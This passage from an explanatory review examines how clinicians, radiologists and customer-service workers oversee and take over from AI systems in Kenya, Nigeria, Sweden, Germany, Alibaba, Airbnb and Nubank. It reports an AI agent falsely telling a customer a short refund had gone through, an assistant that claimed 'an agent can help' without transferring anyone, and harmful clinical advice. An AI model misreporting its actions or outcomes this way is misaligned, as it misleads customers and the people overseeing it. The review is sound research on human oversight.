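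AI Consult did not ask for a reason, so nobody can tell a sensible refusal of this kind from a hurried click. Requiring a reason for every unresolved alert would take time that clinicians seeing five or six patients an hour do not have, and might produce the uninformative answers that Slight and colleagues found in American practices. Penda could instead request reasons for a small random sample of alerts and check them against the clinic's stock and prices.

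The panel's ratings also allow a rough test of appropriate reliance:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe (918 alerts) | 20% | 58% | 22% |
| Neutral (40 alerts) | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe (42 alerts) | 21% | 38% | 40% |

Clinicians rejected unsafe advice almost twice as often as safe advice, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But they fully followed safe and unsafe advice at about the same rate. There were only 42 unsafe cases, so these rates are imprecise.

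An evaluation of the older, on-request version gives further reason for concern. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of them. Of those harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes. By comparison, clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of all visits, although most of the advice was sound.

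### Why better notes may not help patients

Several factors could explain why the trial found better records but no clear benefit to patients. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover whatever the clinician did, as a member of the research team points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefits of treating conditions such as high blood pressure.

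The timing of the trial may have hidden part of the effect. Half of Penda's clinicians had been using AI Consult until four days before the trial began. The trial then randomly reassigned clinicians, so many in the control group may have used the tool recently. If they had learned from its alerts, as Korom and colleagues believe, they would have performed better than clinicians who had never used it.

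It is also possible that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, and the panel judged the record. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this possibility at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Their study included 660 patients and 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas, and each visit followed the same sequence:

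1. A health worker saw the patient and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient.
4. The doctor rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback, and in 95% of visits they said it helped them provide better care. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary medicines but included more useless tests. (These ratings cover only the later part of the study, because a software fault had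 at first shown doctors the original plan before the revised one every time.)

Senior academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 patients, using only the written records. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors who had met these patients found a drop of 4 points, which again could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have better understood the long-term risks, or the clinic doctors may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment. The researchers had picked these 59 cases because the plans seemed especially harmful or had changed a lot, so the gap between the two groups' ratings may not be the same size for ordinary visits.

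Laboratory tests gave a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and one of each was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, only one of which would have been positive. In that case, the model's feedback was to make sure the malaria test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

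Both Kenyan studies measured the quality of care mainly from written records, the method that gave the more favourable result in Nigeria. The Nigerian result does not prove that AI Consult improved only the records, because the two tools and their users differed.

The Nigerian health workers had to commit to a plan before they saw any advice, as in the experiments on deciding first by Buçinca and colleagues and by Kokje and colleagues. AI Consult works similarly, because it comments on a diagnosis only after the clinician has entered one. The Nigerian health workers still filtered advice poorly, following 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. Because everyone drafted first, the study cannot show whether they would have done even worse if they had seen the advice from the start. They also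 knew that their plans would not affect the patient's treatment, which may have made them less careful.

The health workers' notes were part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues instead gave the model the doctor's description of the patient's symptoms, its advice on tests moved somewhat closer to the doctor's choices. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved care further from those choices.

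The health workers recorded a model error in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half said in a final survey that the feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that having to write an explanation for each report put them off. Penda's thumbs-down button needed only a click, and clinicians used it about once every 19 visits, roughly ten times as often. The two figures come from different tools, but a clinic that wants reports of bad advice could reasonably ask for a click first and details later.

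## Breast screening: dividing cases between AI and radiologists

AI Consult comments on visits that a clinician handles in full. In breast screening, AI can also determine how many people look at a case. Screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. Only a few in every thousand turn out to have cancer, so the radiologists who read the scans mostly see healthy breasts.

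European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each scan. In Germany they work independently, and if either finds something suspicious, both discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. There they decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to maintain double reading because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

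Screening software gives each scan a score for how suspicious it looks. Programmes can use the score in several ways:

- One radiologist reads scans with low scores, and two read scans with high scores. The Swedish trial MASAI tested this.
- Two radiologists read every scan, and the software prompts a radiologist who has called a highly suspicious scan normal to look again. The German study PRAIM examined this.
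- The software acts as a third reader. In a design that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, a high score sends the scan to the consensus conference even if both radiologists called it normal.
- No radiologist reads scans with low scores. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which this removed two-thirds of scans from the radiologists' work.

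Only the Spanish design lets the AI make a final decision alone.

### When the AI should decide and when it should hand over

Researchers call the general problem "learning to defer", meaning that software learns when to leave a decision to a person. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the idea back to work from 1970 on the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. The basic rule compares two sums:

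**the AI decides if: its expected error + any cost of using it < the human's expected error + the cost of the human's time**

Otherwise, the AI hands over. The expected error is the chance of each kind of mistake multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose a missed cancer counts as 100 units of harm, an unnecessary recall as 1 and a radiologist's reading time as 0.05, while running the AI costs almost nothing. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

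A low-score scan has a 0.02% chance of showing cancer. If the AI calls it normal, the expected harm is 0.0002 × 100 = 0.02. A radiologist would miss 40% of such faint cancers (0.008) and recall 0.7% of the healthy women (0.007), and the reading time adds 0.05, for a total of 0.065. The AI should decide, because the radiologist's errors would do only slightly less harm (0.015 rather than 0.02), which does not justify the reading time.

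A borderline scan has a 3% chance of showing cancer. Calling it normal has an expected loss of 3 units. Recalling the woman is unnecessary 97% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.97, so it is the AI's better option. A radiologist who misses 15% of these cancers and recalls 20% of the healthy women has an expected loss of 0.694, including the reading time, so the AI should hand the scan to the radiologist.

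| Scan | AI decides | Radiologist decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 0.020 | 0.008 + 0.007 + 0.050 = 0.065 | AI calls it normal |
| Borderline | 0.970 | 0.450 + 0.194 + 0.050 = 0.694 | Radiologist |
| Borderline, and hard for people to read | 0.970 | 1.200 + 0.194 + 0.050 = 1.444 | AI recalls the woman |

In the bottom row, the AI is as unsure as in the row above, but dense breast tissue now hides the cancer from the radiologist, who misses 40% of such cases, so handing the case over makes the expected result worse. The AI's confidence alone therefore can't determine when to hand over a case, and a good rule needs data on human errors as well as the AI's.

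Those errors differ between radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that an American AI workflow mainly benefited general radiologists. Breast imaging specialists showed no significant change in how many cancers they found.

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, was an early medical system of this kind. It used stored cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the eventual diagnosis, to learn when to rely on the AI and when to hand the case to a clinician. Its developers tested it on past cases, whereas MASAI and PRAIM took place in live screening.

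### Choosing a handover rule from pilot data

Many systems use a simpler rule, in which the AI decides whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. Doku proves that raising the threshold is guaranteed to make the AI's remaining decisions more accurate only if the AI is never more accurate on a band of lower-confidence cases than on the cases above it. If an AI is right in 95% of cases with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 but only 92% of those above 0.9, moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 makes its remaining decisions less accurate.

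Doku found that this can happen when conditions change. In data on film ratings over time, a confidence measure based on the number of past ratings broke the pattern as often as choosing cases at random did. Conditions also change in screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) ran Google's mammography AI on new scans without letting it affect care. The scans differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to be reset.

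An organisation can instead test possible rules on a pilot sample. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a method for AI systems in which one model writes an answer and another scores it, with several attempts allowed:

1. The organisation sets a limit on errors, such as 5% of the answers released without review, and an acceptable risk of choosing a rule that breaks the limit, such as 10%.
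2. It lists candidate rules. Each has a minimum score for releasing an answer and a maximum number of attempts before the task goes to a person.
3. It runs the AI on pilot tasks, choosing one of the minimum scores at random for each. Experts grade the first answer that reaches it.
4. For each rule, it calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit. It approves the rule only if that is very unlikely. The standard is stricter when there are many rules, because one of them could easily look good by luck.
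5. It adopts the approved rule that lets the AI handle the most tasks. If no rule passes, experts handle everything.

With these settings, the chosen rule has at least a 90% chance of keeping errors among released answers within 5%. The guarantee is "finite-sample", meaning it holds for the number of answers the experts actually graded, not just for an infinitely large pilot. If there were only one candidate rule, 45 graded answers without an error would be enough to approve it, because a system with a 5% error rate would get 45 in a row right slightly less than 10% of the time.

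Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, with 30 candidate rules. After 1,000 expert gradings, the method usually approved none of the rules, and the AI handled an average of 2.5% of new questions. After 5,000 gradings, the AI handled 24.2%, with errors in about 1.2% of released answers. For comparison, they tried six rules that released an answer after several high scores in a row. Four had error rates between 5.7% and 8.2%, and the other two released at most 1.3% of answers.

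The method would need a large pilot in breast screening because cancers are rare. A programme would need about 2,300 scans that a single rule calls normal, with no missed cancers, to show with the same confidence that the rule misses cancer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such scans. It might also have to wait two years to learn whether any cancers were missed. The guarantee covers only the cases that the AI handles, not how well people do on the cases they receive, which was the problem with the hard-to-read scan. It also assumes that the software and the mix of cases stay the same.

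### MASAI: one reader or two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

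The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist chose to show them, and radiologists were told to do this at the end of the reading. Radiologists could take difficult scans to a consensus meeting, and they always made the final decision.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The table combines the two papers' results with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

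| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening in the AI group found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI.

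Screening found 76 extra cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. If every extra cancer would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the two numbers should be about equal. Chance may explain part of the difference. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would do no good.

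This also affects the trial's sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, which was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). It was calculated by dividing the cancers found at screening by all cancers found in the two years, so finding a harmless cancer raises it too. However, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and the low-grade, non-invasive type that is least likely to become dangerous did not increase. Sánchez (2026) points out in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

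MASAI tested the routing together with the scores and marks, so it cannot separate their effects. The routing clearly accounts for most of the saved readings. It is less likely to explain the extra cancers found, because most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two. The marks may have drawn attention to things radiologists would have overlooked. The scores may also have changed how much evidence radiologists wanted before recalling someone. Hernström and colleagues hoped this would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

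In earlier studies in Sweden and Hungary, one radiologist plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain could come from different software or from giving radiologists the AI's information while they read.

The radiologists often overrode the software. It flagged the most suspicious 1.2% of scans as "extra high risk", and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Automatic recall would have meant about 400 more recalls, in a group that had 1,110 in total. The group's interval cancer rate suggests that these overrides did little harm overall.

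When only one radiologist reads most scans, some cancers don't get a second reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the older of two software versions, 1.7, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. MASAI's rule would have sent the other 12.9% to one radiologist. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of these cancers, so fewer would have missed a second reading.

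The 44% saving is in readings, which may be a small part of a radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that Norway's breast radiologists spent about 9% of their working time reading screening scans. Saving 44% of that would free about 4% of their time. MASAI also used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, in a country where radiologists recall few women. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports less encouraging results from the United States, where a single radiologist normally reads each scan.

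### PRAIM: a prompt to look again

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose to use viewing software from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. The software tagged more than half of scans as "normal" in the case list before the radiologist opened them.

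The software had a "safety net" for the scans that the AI rated highly suspicious, about 1.5% of the total. The radiologist first read the scan without seeing this rating. If the radiologist called the scan normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. The table shows what happened to these scans among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

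| Stage | Scans | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | |
| Radiologist called it normal, so the prompt appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 48% |
| The woman was recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

About one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists saw the prompt only about once in every 165 readings with the software, which makes alert fatigue less likely than with drug alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed these 204 cancers without the prompt, but this may overstate the benefit a little, because the other radiologist might have noticed some of them.

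Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 prompts. Some of the women in those cases may have had cancers that a recall would have found early. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

The alert resembles the advice in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, which people saw only if it contradicted their answer. It has the same weakness, because it doesn't appear if the radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer. It also doesn't appear when a radiologist is about to send a healthy woman's scan to the conference, although the "normal" tag may have the same effect.

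PRAIM also provides real numbers for the handover rule. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal, but radiologists still read them all. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. Finding each cancer took about 15,500 readings and 94 unnecessary recalls. On the invented scale used earlier, those readings and recalls add up to about 870 units per cancer found, far more than the 100 units assigned to a missed cancer. The AI should then decide alone, unless the programme considers a missed cancer at least 870 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. That comparison is a value judgement, which the formula cannot settle.

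Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans the AI tagged normal. The AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found and 15% fewer recalls than the control group.

PRAIM was not randomised, and the control group ended up with more of the suspicious scans, which was a serious problem. Some radiologists used Vara's software to read the scans the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as marks not displaying properly for colleagues using a different program. The researchers corrected for the imbalance by giving more weight to comparable scans, taking into account the AI's tag and which radiologists had read them.

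After the correction, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, which is 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The uncorrected rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Recall rates were higher with AI before the correction (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4 without) but slightly lower after it (37.4 against 38.3). Several other analyses gave similar results, but the findings depend far more on statistical assumptions than MASAI's do.

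More than half of the additional cancers found in PRAIM were non-invasive, compared with less than a third in MASAI. This makes it harder to tell how many women in PRAIM benefited from the diagnosis.

### Changes in vigilance and skill

A radiologist who sees a low score or no marks from the AI may search less carefully. *Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study from 2026, tested this with 10 experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme. They read 60 scans without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 scans where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, readers with AI looked at these scans less often and for less time.

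Such a loss can be worth accepting if the AI misses few cancers. Suppose it misses 10% of them and sensitivity for those falls by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment. Overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points, which the AI offsets if it raises sensitivity for the other 90% by 3.6 points. An earlier eye-tracking study, described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), found that AI improved detection and helped radiologists concentrate on suspicious areas. The same shift in attention could explain both results, since radiologists would find more of the cancers the AI marks and miss more of those it doesn't.

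Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 82.3% of cases when the advice was right, but in only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The advice was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than in real screening, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

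PRAIM weakly suggests that something similar happens in practice. Among scans that the AI tagged normal, radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the control group, where they did not use the AI software. But these rates are based on only 45 cancers and are not adjusted for the radiologists' choice of software. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly higher share of the women whose scans were tagged normal (1.2% against 1.1%), which does not suggest that they were clearing those scans without careful review.

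Whether using AI makes radiologists worse at reading without it is a separate question. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured such a loss, and it was of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients could explain the fall.

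MASAI could not easily have detected such a loss. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. If working with AI had weakened their unaided reading, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the AI would have looked more useful than it was. The control group's detection rate hardly changed, from 5.1 per 1,000 in an early analysis to 5.0 in the full trial, but the trial lasted less than two years. Screening programmes could look for slower changes by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without AI each year and comparing the results over time.

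## Customer service at Alibaba: when a person takes over from an AI agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, on what happens when a person takes over a customer service chat from an AI. The worker has to continue from what the AI has already said, and the customer may be angry by then. A radiologist who gets a scan from screening software, by contrast, sees the same image that the software rated.

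Taobao has about 38,000 customer service workers, who work remotely and follow scripts for common problems. In May 2024, Alibaba introduced an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to carry out several steps of a task by itself. The agent identifies the problem from the customer's order and earlier chats, asks questions, and applies the same scripts as the workers. It handles only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study.

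### How a takeover starts

Each AI chat has a designated worker who supervises it while handling other chats. A takeover can start in three ways:

- Technical escalation: an algorithm detects that the customer wants something the AI cannot handle.
- Emotional escalation: another algorithm detects that the customer is frustrated or doubts the service.
- Worker-started takeover: the worker steps in before either algorithm raises an alarm.

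The worker then finishes the chat. If nobody steps in, the default action is that the AI finishes it.

In one chat, a customer had paid 653 yuan for an order and received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem. After three exchanges a worker took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and returned the rest of the money.

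### Faster chats and lower ratings

In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers to two groups. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised the AI and handled the remaining chats themselves, while 345 handled every chat without it. Wang and colleagues compared how each group changed from the two weeks before, using 680,676 chats from both periods.

For chats that the AI could take, average duration fell by 16.8%. Customers' ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, although only about one chat in six received a rating. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, but this increase was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the estimated increase was 2.5 points and was significant, so the AI may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

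To see where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues divided 11,069 AI chats by how they had gone. They matched each one with a chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The matched chats were similar in subject, customer history, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message.

| How the AI chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
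|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker-started takeover | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.524 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.858 |

(The durations differ from the published ones because Wang and colleagues read changes on a logarithmic scale directly as percentages. This works for small changes, but it turns the 48% fall into 64.6%. The overall fall of 16.8% becomes 15.5%.)

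After technical escalations, workers took longer than those who had handled similar chats from the start, but achieved about the same quality. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure. When workers chose to take over, ratings were lower but there were somewhat fewer repeat contacts, though the drop in repeat contacts could be due to chance.

The study focuses mostly on emotional escalations, but they account for less than a fifth of the fall in ratings. Multiplying each group's change by its share of chats gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the randomised comparison. About two-thirds of that fall comes from chats that nobody took over. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in that group to the AI's way of communicating, because these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. The algorithms and the supervising workers may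 also have missed some unhappy customers, and handling takeovers better would not fix either problem.

### Why the four groups are hard to compare

The workers who supervised the AI were chosen at random, but the chats that escalated were not. The matching uses only what was known when a chat began, but the type of escalation depends on what happened later.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the AI is exactly as good as a human worker, and 10% of customers get angry whoever serves them. Angry customers give a rating of 2 and the others give 4. The emotional escalations then involve only angry customers, so their average rating is 2. The matched chats began the same way, but only 10% of those customers got angry, so their average rating is 3.8. The comparison shows a loss of 1.8 points, although neither the AI nor the takeover did any harm.

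The 0.928-point fall therefore probably overstates how much the AI and the late takeover lowered ratings. In chats without a takeover, ratings were 0.858 points lower. That figure should understate the AI's effect, because the group excludes customers whose anger triggered an alarm, so it is the more convincing of the two results.

Alibaba could have made a fairer comparison by running the same algorithms silently on the chats that people handled alone, as Penda Health did with its alerts in Kenya. The researchers could then have compared customers who became angry at the AI to those who became angry at a person.

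### Late takeovers and reduced effort

Wang and colleagues suggest that emotional escalations have poor results because the AI carries on for too long, the customer gets angry, and the worker who takes over sees little hope and makes less effort. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, gives the same account in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. She calls the worker's reaction learned helplessness, which in psychology means giving up because one's actions seem to make no difference.

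The table shows what workers did after taking over. A language model rated the last three measures, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human judges.

| After the takeover | Technical | Worker-started | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Exchanges with the customer | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 s | 18.7 s | 21.0 s |
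| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 57.5% | 56.6% | 44.4% |
| Quality of solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |

The largest gap is in the worker's share of exchanges, but that share is a poor measure of effort because it also depends on how long the AI chatted with the customer first. Based on the averages, the AI had about seven exchanges before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one. If workers had put 5.5 exchanges into the emotional chats, as they did in the technical ones, their share would still have been only about 45%.

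The remaining differences are small, apart from the drop in initiative. They also have other possible causes. When a person takes over late, the AI may already have asked the obvious questions and offered the obvious solutions, and an angry customer may leave early.

Differences in effort also don't easily explain the ratings after worker-started takeovers. Workers put in about as much effort after these takeovers as after technical escalations, and both kinds came early in the chat. But ratings fell by 0.524 points in one group and hardly at all in the other. The customer's mood at the time of the takeover could explain this difference, because workers often stepped in at early signs of frustration.

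The evidence that stepping in earlier helps is mixed. Ratings fell by 0.4 points less after worker-started takeovers than after emotional escalations, but given the published margins of error, that difference could be due to chance. The difference in repeat contacts, about nine percentage points, is probably not due to chance. But workers chose which chats to take over, and may have chosen the ones they knew how to fix.

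An experiment could separate the effect of takeover timing from that of customer type by making the emotional alarm more sensitive in a random half of chats. Workers would take over earlier in those chats, while the customers in both halves would be similar. The experiment would also show how much of the time the AI was meant to save is lost to false alarms.

Frustration may be hard to detect reliably. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI agent that questions customers and directs them to the right help. More than 90% of its handovers were appropriate, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have. But automated and human ratings of qualities such as empathy and frustration agreed only about 60% of the time.

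### Pay and the gain on other chats

Pay may also have affected workers' effort. For chats that the AI could not take, Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, multiplied by a quality bonus. For chats that the AI could take, Alibaba paid them by the number of chats regardless of who resolved them, apparently without the quality bonus. A worker could therefore earn as much from a chat that the AI finished alone as from a long attempt to calm an angry customer. Alibaba could test whether pay affects effort by offering a random half of supervisors a quality bonus for the chats they take over.

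The AI also affected chats that it never handled. Workers who supervised it finished their other chats 1.8% faster and received ratings 0.091 points higher on them, with no change in repeat contacts. This result is more reliable than the comparison of escalation types because it rests directly on the random assignment of workers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI freed workers to concentrate on these chats. But supervising workers spent only about six seconds less away from each one, compared with an average time away of over three and a half minutes. The pay rules could have contributed by rewarding quality in these same chats.

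The AI could take so few chats that the small gain on the others offset the large loss. Across all chats, ratings rose by an estimated 0.055 points, which was not statistically significant. If both effects stayed the same size, they would cancel out once the AI took about 18% of chats. But the effects would probably change, since workers would have more chats to supervise and fewer of their own.

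A company could instead assign some workers only to supervise the AI. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had already frustrated, and could lose touch with ordinary service work. Lu suggests giving these workers extra training, incentives and recognition.

### Counting handovers at Airbnb and Nubank

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, and 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person when a company uses generative AI for service. It can be hard to measure whether customers actually reach one.

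*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Airbnb's support assistant. In the old version, one model both decided what to do and wrote the reply, so it could write "an agent can help" without transferring anyone. In the new version, the model that decides what to do must call a specific tool to escalate, and the call records a reason code. A smaller model writes the reply and cannot start an escalation. Cases that the system identifies as safety-sensitive go to a person whatever the model decides.

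Airbnb compared the two versions in a randomised test with 2,674 users in March 2026. Replies offering to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and replies that transferred a customer who had asked for a person fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the rate at which customers reached a person hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, so counting only the replies would have greatly overstated the drop in handovers.

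Zhao and colleagues treat the steady rate as evidence that the new version does not keep customers from human help. But the same number of handovers could involve different people, so the steady rate does not establish that the right customers got that help. The share of customers who solved their problem without a person rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12.

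Satisfaction scores can mislead too. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at the digital bank Nubank that hand over to a person if a request falls outside their instructions, they cannot get the necessary data, or their confidence is low. The bank measures satisfaction separately for AI and human service, so it can raise the AI's score by sending frustrated customers to people. Taobao's ratings avoid this problem because they cover the whole chat, including the part after a takeover.

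For questions about card deliveries, however, Nubank improved satisfaction without sending more customers to people. Compared with an early version that could only search for information or transfer the customer, its AI agent scored 37 points higher on a measure of whether customers would recommend the service. The share of customers served without a person rose by 29 percentage points. The developers had added a way to detect frustration and escalate early. They had also let the agent send replacement cards, so the most common type of solution no longer needed a handover. The test does not show how much each change contributed to the results.

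Across five services, the AI agents scored between 1.1 and 23.6 points below expert human workers, with the largest gap in debt management. The comparison may understate the gap, because people get the cases that the AI could not handle.

### What the person receives

Nubank passes the full conversation to the person who takes over, but many companies seem to do less. The Independent Singapore's *Nearly 8 in 10 Singapore consumers ditch AI agents when bots fail* reports a survey by the communications company Twilio in which 64% of respondents said the human worker knew at least something about their earlier conversation with the AI. The other 36% may have had to start again.

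Taobao's workers could follow the AI's chats on a dedicated screen, so a lack of information probably does not explain the poor results of emotional escalations. Workers still had to read what had happened while the customer waited, and in emotional escalations the customer was angry and there was about twice as much to read as in technical ones.

Notes could shorten that wait. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool at Airbnb that writes short notes during a conversation, which workers can correct. Sites that adopted it reduced handling time by 3% compared with sites that received a summary only at the end. The saving was 9% in cases involving three or more workers, where each had to catch up on what the others had done. Customers' scores did not change. The sites were not randomised. The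 handovers were also between people, so notes might help more or less when a worker takes over from an AI.

Good notes should include what the AI tried and why it failed. A worker who lacks that information may offer the customer something the AI has already found to be impossible. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem between their two models. An early version passed on only the sources for the reply, which left out facts such as why an action was unavailable.

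Customers may also not realise that a person has taken over. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment in which 138 workers received AI suggestions for their replies. When a worker replied very quickly after a chatbot had failed, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved their mood. The slightly longer delays after emotional escalations at Taobao are therefore doubtful evidence of low effort. A company could test whether an opening message that correctly describes the customer's problem reassures people as well as a pause does, without making them wait.

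## Robotaxis: asking a remote human for an answer

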